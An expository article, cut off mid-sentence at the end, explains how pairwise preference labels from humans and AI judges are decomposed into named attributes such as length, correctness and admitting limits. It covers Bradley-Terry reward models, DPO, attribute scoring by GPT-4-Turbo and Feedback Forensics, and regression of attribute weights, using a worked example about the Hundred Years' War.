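# What Human and AI Preference Datasets Encode: Decomposing Preference Labels into Attributes

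## Preference labels and what it means to decompose them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge chose. The judge may be a person or an AI model. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these labels in large numbers to train models to give responses like the chosen ones and to rank finished models against one another. The prompt and its two responses form a preference pair. The label on the pair is a single A or B and does not record why the judge chose that response.

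Developers rely on such labels because many qualities of a response are hard to define. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour. A user may want a funny reply, but it is very hard to write criteria that a program could use to score how funny a reply is. Comparing replies avoids the need for such criteria. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* points out that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

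This convenience has a drawback, which an invented pair of responses illustrates. A user asks how long the Hundred Years' War lasted and how many people died in it. Response A is four paragraphs long. It explains the causes of the war, names the main battles, estimates the number of dead, and states flatly that the war lasted exactly one hundred years, from 1337 to 1437. The war ended in 1453, so A gets the main question wrong. Response B is two sentences long. It gives the war's length as 116 years, from 1337 to 1453, and adds, "I don't know of a reliable figure for the dead."

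If the judge chooses A, the reason could be its detail, its assured tone or simply its length. B's admission of ignorance may have irritated the judge, or the judge may have missed A's wrong date because they knew no medieval history. A choice of B would be just as hard to interpret, since B is correct, brief and candid. Because the long answer in this pair is also the false one, we cannot tell from one label whether the judge likes long answers or tolerates false ones.

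### Who chooses

How much a label reveals depends partly on who the judge was and what instructions they had. HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers, hired mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, chatted with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so those choices must be reversed to get preferences for harmlessness.

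Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but it did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A vote for response A from such a worker is weak evidence that the worker accepts errors, because the worker may not have made the effort to check the date.

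Other datasets record more about the judge. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 participants from many countries, who scored the responses and filled in a survey on their background and how they want models to behave. Community Alignment gave its annotators the same instruction as PRISM, to start conversations guided by their values. However, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single model wrote all four candidate responses to each prompt and was instructed to make them differ in values. In MultiPref, crowdworkers and domain experts label the same pairs.

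Experts still disagree with one another. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far apart experts' ratings of the same pair of code samples are. It omits the usual agreement scores on the grounds that a subjective choice has no gold standard to agree with.

Users of public platforms also produce labels, without any instructions. On Chatbot Arena, a website since renamed LMArena and then Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and finds that they agree well with those of expert raters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the data does not identify voters, so one person may have cast many votes. The Reddit dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, takes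 its pairs from comments under the same post and its labels from Reddit users' votes. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that it has 385,563 items from 18 subject areas, such as anthropology and legal advice. People wrote its responses, whereas models wrote those in HH-RLHF.

Language models can also act as judges, and researchers call the labels they produce AI feedback. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 32 language models a query and two responses, asked which response better addressed the query, and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "A" and to "B" as its next word. Models tend to favour the response in a particular position regardless of its content, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This produces a binary label in the same format as a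 human one. Model judges are attractive mostly because they are cheaper than human annotators. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes them as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very expensive to collect.

A preference label usually records less information than the judgement behind it, whoever made it. HH-RLHF's interface let workers say how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Lambert says that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" like this.

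### What developers do with the labels

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the three usual phases of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect preference labels, and train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. The penalty matters because the reward model is only accurate for responses like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the language model can also end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

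Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same process, except that a model is the judge. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues describe, humans contribute only a written rubric of what the judging model should look for.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls this objective the foundation of modern preference alignment methods.

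Evaluation also needs judges. In "LLM-as-a-judge" testing, a model compares or grades the outputs of other models. AlpacaEval 2.0, for instance, uses 805 queries and reports how often the judge prefers the tested model's response to a reference answer by GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. MT-Bench uses 80 two-round conversations, and its judge rates each response on its own from 1 to 10. Chatbot Arena instead ranks models by human votes.

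### Why training picks up whatever predicts the label

Reward models, DPO and Arena's rankings share one piece of statistics, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

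If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. The gap between the scores is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance to B's. Arena applies the same formula to models, with one score per model instead of one per response.

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Labels therefore don't show whether either response was good. A judge who picks the less bad of two bad answers leaves the same record as a judge who picks the better of two excellent ones. Arena has a "both are bad" button, but analysts usually discard those votes, as Li and colleagues did.

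To train a reward model, developers look for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, they minimise the average over all pairs of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Now take any feature $f$ of a response that the model can detect, say its length, and let the model add $c \cdot f(y)$ to its score. Differentiating the average loss with respect to $c$ gives

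$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-p)\,\big(f(y_w) - f(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the recorded choice. If chosen responses tend to have more of $f$ than rejected ones, in pairs that the model does not yet predict well, this quantity is negative, and training pushes $c$ up. Nothing in the expression refers to what the judge noticed or what the developer wanted.

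Suppose every pair differs by one unit of length, the longer response wins 60% of the time, and length is the model's only input. The best-fitting value of $c$ is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The value is the same whether judges wanted more detail, mistook length for effort, or saw longer responses that happened to come from the better of two models. Movva and colleagues point out more generally that a model can learn a feature even if that feature doesn't cause people's choices.

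DPO does not escape this. Rafailov and colleagues show that a language model $\pi_\theta$ in training, compared with its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, defines a reward of its own:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Substituting this reward into the loss above gives the DPO loss. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. If the label on the Hundred Years' War pair is A, the update favours everything in A, including the detail, the confident tone and the year 1437.

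Bai and colleagues found a similar real case. They tested their reward models on response pairs for which researchers had already chosen the better answer. One prompt asked how American presidential elections work. The better reply said "I don't know" and suggested a web search, while the worse one was a fluent account of the Electoral College with the wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the fluent account much higher. They got 86% of the test set right, and the three pairs they got wrong with high confidence each matched an admission of ignorance with a polished but misleading answer. Bai and colleagues caution that unfamiliar material may explain part of the failure, because researchers wrote the misleading reply by hand and the reward models had trained only on machine-written text.

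### The choice as a weighted sum

A reward model can predict choices well without giving anyone a reason for them. Lambert lists what its single number has to absorb: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface on the screen. Decomposition tries to pull some of these apart again. It replaces the unexplained gap between two scores with a sum over attributes, which are features that a person can name:

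$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) \;\approx\; \sum_k w_k \,\big(a_k(A) - a_k(B)\big)$$

The term $a_k(A)$ is an attribute scorer's rating of how strongly response A shows attribute $k$. Researchers estimate the attribute weight $w_k$ from the labels. It is the change in the log-odds of a response being chosen when that response shows more of attribute $k$ than its rival and the other scored attributes are equal. Li and colleagues simplify the attribute differences to +1 if A shows more of the attribute than B, 0 if both show it equally, and −1 if A shows less.

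In that simplified form, the log-odds of choosing A in the example pair are

$$w_{\text{long}} + w_{\text{confident}} - w_{\text{no severe error}} - w_{\text{admits limits}}$$

A judge can value correctness highly and still favour A if length and confidence together weigh more. If the judge dislikes admissions of ignorance, $w_{\text{admits limits}}$ is negative, and subtracting it helps A further. We can't determine four unknown weights from one label, but we can from thousands, as long as they include pairs in which the long answer is the correct one and pairs in which the confident answer is short.

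*DecipherPref* (Hu et al., 2023) applied the idea before Li and colleagues, using a relative of the Bradley-Terry model to recover the factors behind human judgements of text. The qualities people liked most varied with the task and genre, but their dislikes were more consistent: outputs that were too short, went off topic or contained invented facts. Response B could be criticised for being too short and response A for inventing facts, so it is reasonable to expect judges to disagree about which is better.

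*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) extends the approach from the choices models make as judges to the text they write, and finds that models come closer to human preferences when judging than when writing. An attribute weight estimated from a model's labels is therefore a poor guide to how that model will answer a question.

The sum relies on the strong assumption, acknowledged by Li and colleagues, that each attribute contributes independently of the others. Real judges may not work that way. For example, someone might welcome "I don't know" alongside a correct date but resent it as the entire answer. A single weight for admitting limits would average the two reactions and describe neither.

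The responses in a dataset also limit what its labels can reveal, whichever formula is used. Movva and colleagues split the making of a dataset into three steps: someone writes a prompt, someone or something produces the responses, and a judge adds the label. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the labels hold no evidence about how much the judges care about politeness. They call the attributes on which paired responses differ the dataset's measurable preferences. Those that also predict which response won are its expressed preferences. In the example pair, length, confidence, correctness and candour can be measured, but neither response contains a joke, so the label can't show whether the judge values humour.

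## Choosing the attributes and scoring responses on them

Before researchers can estimate the weights in this sum, they have to choose the attributes, define them, and score each response on them. An attribute left off the list can't receive a weight, but if judges care about it, its influence may show up in the weights of listed attributes that tend to occur with it. For example, if a list includes length but not detail, a preference for detail will look like a preference for long responses.

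### A list of 29 attributes

Li and colleagues wrote their list of attributes by hand, drawing on criteria from three earlier studies. They applied it to about 5,200 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. The pairs covered ten kinds of request, such as code, creative writing and advice, plus a group of unsafe queries.

| Group | Attributes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (21) | harmless, grammatically correct, well formatted, non-repetitive, funny, uses rhetorical devices, admits limits, clear, friendly, uses informal expressions, contains rich information, persuasive, polite, complex words and sentences, step-by-step, novel, interactive, uses supporting materials, authoritative, relevant, lengthy | 0 to 3 (word count for length) |
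| Query-specific (5) | clarifies the user's intent, shows empathy, satisfies constraints, supports the user's stances, corrects the user's mistakes | 0 to 3, where the query makes the attribute applicable |
| Errors (3) | no severe errors, no moderate errors, no minor errors | number of errors |

GPT-4-Turbo scored every attribute except length, which a program measured. Few attributes are as easy to compute as length. For instance, the number of caution phrases in a response correlates only weakly with how safe people perceive it to be.

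For the basic attributes, Li and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo both responses together, to keep its standard consistent, and had it rate each one from 0 (doesn't match the attribute's description at all) to 3 (matches perfectly). They left the user's query out of the instructions for every attribute except relevance and novelty, because they found that it disturbed the ratings. The drawback is that a response's meaning can depend on the query. For example, whether "Yes, you can safely mix those" is harmless depends on which chemicals the user asked about.

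The descriptions that GPT-4-Turbo received are more specific than the attribute names:

- **Harmless** means free of dangerous, offensive, insulting or inappropriate content, and free of discrimination. A refusal and an innocuous answer can both earn a 3.
- **Funny** means written with wit or comic timing, often with puns, jokes or playful language meant to make the user laugh. A scorer could reasonably give credit for a joke that falls flat.
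- **Admits limits** means that the response explicitly acknowledges a mistake or something the assistant can't do, such as look up recent information on the internet.

Two other descriptions deliberately exclude accuracy. A response counts as authoritative if its tone is confident and decisive, even if some of its content is wrong. It contains rich information if it seems detailed at first glance, whether or not the details are accurate. Separating these attributes from accuracy makes it easier to distinguish a judge's preference for confident answers from a preference for correct ones.

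### Attributes that depend on the query

Li and colleagues scored the query-specific attributes in two rounds because these attributes don't apply to every query. For example, a response can't correct a user's mistake if the user hasn't made one. GPT-4-Turbo first read the query alone and answered five questions about it: whether the intent was clear, whether the user expressed feelings, and what explicit constraints, subjective stances, and mistakes or biases the query contained. It then scored the two responses only on the attributes that applied. Users stated explicit constraints in 1,418 queries but expressed feelings in only 121.

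GPT-4-Turbo scored each constraint, stance or mistake separately, and the researchers averaged the results. For a mistake, a response got 3 for pointing it out and correcting it, 2 for correcting it silently, 1 for pointing it out without a correction, and 0 for doing neither.

Errors in the responses needed a different procedure. Li and colleagues first asked GPT-4-Turbo whether it had enough knowledge to check the responses, and excluded the samples where it answered no. GPT-4-Turbo then used a reference answer it had written independently to help it list factual errors, contradictions of the query, calculation mistakes and faulty code. It graded each error as minor, moderate or severe, where a severe error makes the response totally wrong.

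The last step converts each pair of scores into the +1, 0 or −1 used in the regression. Length and relevance have higher thresholds than the other attributes. Li and colleagues treat two responses as equal in length unless the shorter one has fewer than 70% as many words as the longer one, and they count a difference in relevance only if one response scores 0 and the other does not.

In one of their published examples, a user wanted a Saturday itinerary for Paris with no museums or slow activities, and preferably with vegan food. Response A was 102 words long. Response B was 346 words long, included a museum, and scheduled dinner twice. The user chose A. On GPT-4-Turbo's scores, A leads on grammar, clarity, lack of repetition, constraints, support for the user's stances and all three error attributes. B leads on length and rich information, and the two tie on every other attribute.

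The example also shows two weaknesses. The request to avoid museums appears in the constraints, the user's stances, and B's list of errors, so one fault in B changes several attributes at once, and the regression has to divide its effect among them. GPT-4-Turbo also scores A inconsistently, giving A full marks for respecting the vegan preference but recording a moderate error because the restaurant A suggests for dinner is not known as vegan.

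### Checking GPT-4-Turbo's scores

Four of the researchers checked the scores on 50 randomly selected pairs of responses. They agreed with 93.1% of the basic ratings and 85.1% of the detected errors. They accepted every listed error for 75 of the 100 responses, and judged that GPT-4-Turbo had missed no errors in 90 of them.

Agreement was very high for the three attributes defined above, at 98% for funny, 95% for admits limits and 94% for harmless. But these ratings hardly vary. The average rating for funny across the dataset is 0.08, and the lowest rating above 0 is 1, so at most about 8% of responses can have received anything other than 0. A scorer that always answered 0 would therefore match GPT-4-Turbo at least 92% of the time. Similarly, the average for harmless is 2.90, so always answering 3 would match it about 90% of the time or more. Among 100 responses, we would expect at most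 about eight to contain any humour, so the 98% is weak evidence that GPT-4-Turbo recognises a joke when there is one.

The check also made agreement easy, because the researchers saw each rating before they assessed it, and accepting a plausible 2 is easier than arriving at the same 2 unaided. Since they had written the definitions themselves, their agreement suggests that GPT-4-Turbo applied those definitions as they intended, but it can't show that the Arena users who voted saw the same qualities in the responses. The check didn't directly test the comparisons that the regression uses, either. Someone could find a 3 for A's clarity and a 2 for B's both reasonable and still think that B was clearer.

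For some attributes there was almost nothing to check. The sample contained no scores for empathy and only four for correcting the user's mistakes.

### Picking the response that shows more

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that skips the separate ratings. Its scorer, by default a model, reads both responses and picks the one that shows an attribute more. It can answer "Both" or "None" when a choice makes no sense. The paper argues that it is easier to tell which of two responses is friendlier than to devise a friendliness scale that stays consistent across thousands of responses.

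Li and colleagues had also tried direct comparison but abandoned it because it registered too many slight differences. A scale from 0 to 3 hides such differences, since two almost equally friendly responses will usually get the same rating. By contrast, the instructions in Feedback Forensics forbid ties whenever an attribute applies and require an answer even if the scorer is unsure. In a sample of 10,000 Arena conversations, the scorer named one response as more verbose in 96% of pairs.

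The toolkit's standard list has 40 attributes, which Findeis and colleagues call personality traits. They cover format, tone, engagement and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), safety and harm, and reasoning. The researchers compiled the list from published work on model quirks and annotator biases, online discussions, and attributes found by automatic discovery tools. They looked for traits that several sources mentioned, that had performed well in their own experiments, and that they thought might be insightful, though some entries meet only two of these conditions. Selecting partly on performance makes the list useful, but it also favours attributes that the method can already detect. The researchers say the list is necessarily incomplete and encourage users to add to it.

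Some attributes are near-opposites, so we can use them to test the scorer's consistency. If one response is more verbose, the other should normally be more concise. But on the Arena data, "more verbose" applied in 96% of pairs and "more concise" in only 47%. The scorer evidently treats "concise" as meaning more than "shorter", or it is inconsistent about when the attribute applies.

Findeis and colleagues also compared model scorers with people. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Arena pairs on ten traits without seeing the model scorers' answers, which is a stricter test than asking people to approve existing scores. For each trait, they decided whether it applied to the pair and, if so, which response showed it more.

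Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, in the configuration the researchers chose, matched the combined human labels 80% of the time on whether a trait applied and 88% of the time on which response showed it more. Random answers would score 50% on either. These averages are close to the two researchers' agreement with each other, but Gemini's agreement with the humans varied widely by trait. It picked the same response as they did 95% of the time for verbosity and only 64% of the time for factual correctness. When both researchers thought factual correctness applied, they agreed with each other on it 90% of the time. Requiring several Gemini votes to be unanimous raised Gemini's agreement on factual correctness to 78% but tripled the cost, so the main experiments use a single vote.

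People had trouble deciding whether a trait applied at all. The two researchers agreed on this 82% of the time, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It averaged 0.34 and fell to 0.09 for politeness.

The ten traits did not include humour, harmful content or admitted limitations, so the study has no direct human check of how well the scorer detects them.

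### Datasets with built-in attribute ratings

Some datasets include attribute ratings, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a scorer. The attributes are the ones the dataset's creators wanted to train models to have.

Nvidia's HelpSteer series uses human raters. Nvidia had trained models on Open Assistant, a dataset made by volunteers, and found that the responses could be inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too wordy. For *HelpSteer* (2023), it therefore had contractors rate 37,120 responses on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, as well as overall helpfulness, each from 0 to 4. *ORBIT* (2026) uses the dataset to test a method for making models more helpful, coherent and concise.

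HelpSteer had one rater per response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) required at least three for each of its 21,362 new responses. The raters often disagreed at first, but agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for helpfulness and from 0.17 to 0.43 for coherence, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The improvement came partly from clearer guidelines and partly from filtering. The team kept only the three most similar sets of ratings for each response, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings were still too far apart. In total, they excluded about half of the annotations.

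Discarding disagreement makes sense for training a reward model, which learns poorly from noisy data. It is less suitable for studying what people prefer, because some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in taste. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can disagree without misunderstanding the task.

In the finished dataset, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues suggest that nearly all the newer responses are coherent, so their helpfulness depends on factual accuracy. But the same person rated both attributes, so the correlation could also come from a good overall impression raising both scores. It is hard to tell these explanations apart because the dataset contains few responses that are correct but unhelpful, or helpful but incorrect.

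*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaces human raters with GPT-4. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts, each answered by four models drawn from a pool of 17. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given all four responses together, with a written description of each score, and had to provide a rationale. Cui and colleagues also told the responding models to follow randomly selected principles, such as honesty. The resulting variation in responses makes more preferences measurable in later analysis.

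Cui and colleagues then tested whether rating attributes separately improves on a single overall score. They trained one reward model on a mix of human-labelled data and averaged attribute ratings, and another on the same mix with GPT-4's overall ratings in place of the attribute ratings. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions, the model trained with attribute ratings predicted 65.2% of choices and the other predicted 62.0%. On three other human datasets, the two were within about one percentage point of each other. Cui and colleagues note that GPT-4 gave overall ratings to one response at a time but rated the attributes of all four responses together. The advantage on WebGPT may therefore come from showing GPT-4 the responses side by side.

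Neither HelpSteer2 nor UltraFeedback has a score for humour, friendliness or harmlessness, though HelpSteer2's annotators were told to flag unsafe content. UltraFeedback rewards admissions of ignorance because its definition of honesty includes expressing uncertainty. HelpSteer has no separate attribute for such admissions, so they can affect the ratings only through another attribute, such as helpfulness.

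### How attribute scores mislead

An attribute's name does not reliably indicate what a dataset measures. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses UltraFeedback's instructions for generating responses. Its appendix has an instruction to be open about uncertainty under "truthfulness" and an instruction to stick to the facts under "honesty". Cui and colleagues define the two words the other way round. This may be a mistake, but an analyst who matched the two sources by attribute name would be comparing different things.

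Different scorers can also apply the same wording differently. Findeis and colleagues compared responses from ten models with GPT-4o's and scored them twice, once with Gemini-2.5-Flash and once with Anthropic's Claude-Haiku-4.5. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that a model shows the trait more than GPT-4o does. For humour, the Gemini scorer gave GPT-5.3-Chat 0.03 and the Claude scorer gave it 0.46. For politeness, the Gemini scorer gave Gemini-2.5-Pro 0.47 and the Claude scorer gave it −0.22. But the two scorers ranked the models in a similar order on most traits. Where both found a significant difference, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time, so the direction of a result is more trustworthy than its size.

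A more serious problem arises when the scorer shares the judge's mistakes. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo scored the attributes, wrote the reference answers, and was also one of the 32 model judges. Suppose it wrongly dated the end of the Hundred Years' War to 1437. It would find no error in response A's dates and a severe one in response B's, and as a judge it might choose A because of the same mistake. The regression would then suggest that GPT-4-Turbo favours correct answers, although it had only favoured the answer that matched its mistake. A human who knew the right date and chose B would appear not to mind errors. Asking GPT-4-Turbo whether it has enough knowledge to check an answer helps only if it can detect the gaps in that knowledge.

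A scorer can also confuse one attribute with another. Findeis and colleagues found that their scorer tended to pick the same response as more factually correct, better structured, more verbose and more confident. They consider the link plausible, but warn that the scorer's biases may exaggerate it. If the scorer mistakes tidy formatting for accuracy, the weight for correctness will include some of the judges' preference for it.

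Finally, many attributes rarely distinguish the two responses. Findeis and colleagues report how often a selection of traits did so in three datasets:

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | 27% | 14% | 36% |
| Contains less harmful information | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Uses more humour | 5% | 2% | 1% |

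Li and colleagues analysed each kind of request separately, using 400 pairs for most of them. If the two responses differed in humour in 5% of those pairs, its weight would be estimated from about 20 choices, and a few mistaken scores could change it noticeably. People may still care about an attribute that rarely appears. Someone who asks for a joke, for example, may care about humour more than anything else in the response.

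### Scoring the example pair

We can now score the two answers about the Hundred Years' War. The ratings below are illustrative and apply the published definitions by hand.

| Attribute in Li and colleagues | A | B | Comparison | Pick under the nearest Feedback Forensics trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3 | 3 | 0 | None |
| Funny | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Lengthy | four paragraphs | two sentences | +1 | A |
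| Authoritative | 3 | 2 | +1 | A |
| Contains rich information | 3 | 1 | +1 | no equivalent |
| No severe errors | 1 error | 0 errors | −1 | B |
| Admits limits | 0 | 2 | −1 | B |

None of the five query-specific attributes applies. The user's intent is clear, and the query contains no constraints, feelings, stances or mistakes.

Two of the ratings are debatable. A gets the length of the war wrong, but it also answers a second question, about the number of dead, so a scorer might call the error moderate rather than total. The pair would then be evidence about a different attribute, with its own weight.

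B's admission is harder to classify. "I don't know of a reliable figure for the dead" admits a gap in knowledge, but the definition Li and colleagues use mentions mistakes and things the assistant can't do, so a strict scorer could give B a 0. The corresponding trait in Feedback Forensics explicitly includes uncertainty, so a scorer using it would clearly pick B. If B does get a 0, the two responses tie on admitting limits. Then, if a judge rejected B only because "I don't know" irritated them, the scores would not reflect that reason, and the regression would have to attribute the choice to A's length, confidence and detail.

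## Turning attribute scores into weights

After scoring, each preference pair becomes a row containing one comparison per attribute and the judge's choice. Researchers then look for the weights that best fit the choices across hundreds or thousands of rows.

### Fitting the weights

Li and colleagues use logistic regression. If $\phi_k$ is the comparison on attribute $k$ (+1, 0 or −1), the predicted chance that the judge chooses A is

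$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{29} w_k\,\phi_k\Big)$$

The formula has no constant term, so two responses that tie on every attribute each have a 50% chance.

Log-odds are hard to interpret, so Li and colleagues convert each weight into a "degree of preference", $\sigma(w_k)$. This is the probability that a response wins if it scores higher than its rival on attribute $k$ and the same on the other 28. A weight of 0 gives 50% and a weight of 0.41 gives 60%. A negative weight gives less than 50%, which indicates a dislike of the attribute.

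With 29 weights and only 400 noisy choices for most kinds of request, an ordinary regression can easily produce large weights by luck. Li and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian regression, which combines the data with a prior, a starting assumption about which weights are plausible. They chose a Laplace distribution with a scale of $b = 0.1$:

$$p(w_k) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|w_k|/b}$$

This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and is symmetric, so every attribute starts out equally likely to help or hurt a response. About 95% of the distribution lies between −0.3 and 0.3, which means that before any data comes in, a degree of preference below 43% or above 57% is considered unlikely.

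Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed choices gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of weights is given the data. Li and colleagues drew 6,000 samples from the posterior and averaged them. They did this ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the data each time, and averaged the ten results. They used the left-out tenths to help choose $b$.

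### What the prior does to rare attributes

This prior subtracts $10\,|w_k|$ from the log-likelihood for each attribute. Only an attribute that separates many pairs can improve the log-likelihood enough to outweigh this penalty.

Suppose the responses differ in humour in 20 of 400 pairs, and the funnier response wins all 20. Without a prior, the best-fitting weight would be infinite. With this prior, and if humour is unrelated to the other attributes, the estimated weight is only about 0.33, which corresponds to a 58% degree of preference. If the funnier response wins 16 of the 20, the weight drops to about 0.12, or 53%. A reader who saw only the 53% would conclude that judges hardly care about humour, although they chose the funnier response in 80% of the pairs where humour differed.

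This caution is sensible, since 20 choices are weak evidence. But a degree of preference near 50% can then mean either that the judges are indifferent to the attribute or that too few pairs differed on it.

A similar problem appears in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 outputs from 1 to 5, and another group marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then predicted the ratings from the errors using lasso regression, which sets weak effects to exactly zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had a weight of zero, and each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs. Hosking and colleagues expect harmful content to affect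 ratings in general, and attribute its zero weight to its rarity.

The prior distorts a comparison of two judges on one attribute less than a comparison of a common attribute with a rare one for the same judge. In the study by Li and colleagues, every judge chose between the same pairs, so the prior shrinks their weights for a given attribute in a similar way.

### What 80% accuracy means

The fitted weights predicted 78.1% of the human choices and 86.8% of GPT-4-Turbo's. They predicted around 80% for most of the other models, but only 63.2% for LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from Meta. A prediction counts as correct if the judge chose the response with the higher predicted probability, whether that was 51% or 95%. Random guessing would be right half the time.

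Li and colleagues don't say whether they measured accuracy on the pairs they left out when fitting the weights. If they used the pairs they fitted the weights to, the accuracy figures are somewhat inflated.

The "human" judge is a large group of Arena users, who may disagree with one another, whereas GPT-4-Turbo is a single judge. GPT-4-Turbo also scored the attributes, so its choices should be easier to predict from those scores. The gap between the human and GPT-4-Turbo figures therefore doesn't show that people pay less attention to these attributes. The low figure for LLaMA-2-7B probably reflects inconsistent choices, as Li and colleagues suggest.

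High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the individual weights are right. If longer responses nearly always contain more information, we can move weight from "lengthy" to "contains rich information" and explain the preferences differently, with little effect on the predictions or the accuracy of about 80%.

### Predicting the choice in the example pair

We can now estimate the chance that each judge picks response A, the long answer with the wrong date. For avoiding severe errors, Li and colleagues report an average degree of preference of 62.86% for humans and 76.19% for GPT-4-Turbo. The conversion back to a weight is

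$$w = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

which gives about 0.53 for humans and 1.16 for GPT-4-Turbo. These are approximate, because the percentages are averages over different kinds of request. For the other attributes we will use **invented** weights: 0.30 (human) and 0.10 (model) for length, and −0.20 and −0.05 for admitting limits. To keep the sum short, confidence and detail get a weight of zero.

A is longer, B avoids the severe error, and B admits a limit, so the log-odds of choosing A are:

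- **Human judge:** 0.30 − 0.53 − (−0.20) = −0.03, or a 49% chance
- **GPT-4-Turbo:** 0.10 − 1.16 − (−0.05) = −1.01, or a 27% chance

The human judge is almost equally likely to choose A or B. The judge does penalize the error, which alone would reduce A's chance to 37%. A's length and the judge's dislike of B's admission offset almost all of that reduction.

The answer also depends on how the scorer judges the responses. A scorer might call A's error moderate, or decide that B's "I don't know" doesn't count as admitting a limit. The published averages for avoiding moderate errors are 52.45% for humans and 58.00% for GPT-4-Turbo, which correspond to weights of about 0.10 and 0.32.

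| How the scorer rates the pair | Chance that the human judge picks A | Chance that GPT-4-Turbo picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Severe error in A; B admits limits | 49% | 27% |
| Severe error in A; B's admission doesn't count | 44% | 26% |
| Moderate error in A; B admits limits | 60% | 46% |

Changing "severe" to "moderate" shifts the human prediction by 11 percentage points and the model's by 19, with no change to either response.

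### Strength and win-rate change

Other researchers summarise the same kind of data with different measures. Findeis and colleagues use strength, which requires no regression. They calculate relevance, the share of pairs in which the scorer says that one response shows a trait more than the other. Within those pairs, they measure how often the trait and the preference label point to the same response. Since the order of the responses is random, they would agree half the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa for an observed agreement of $p$ becomes

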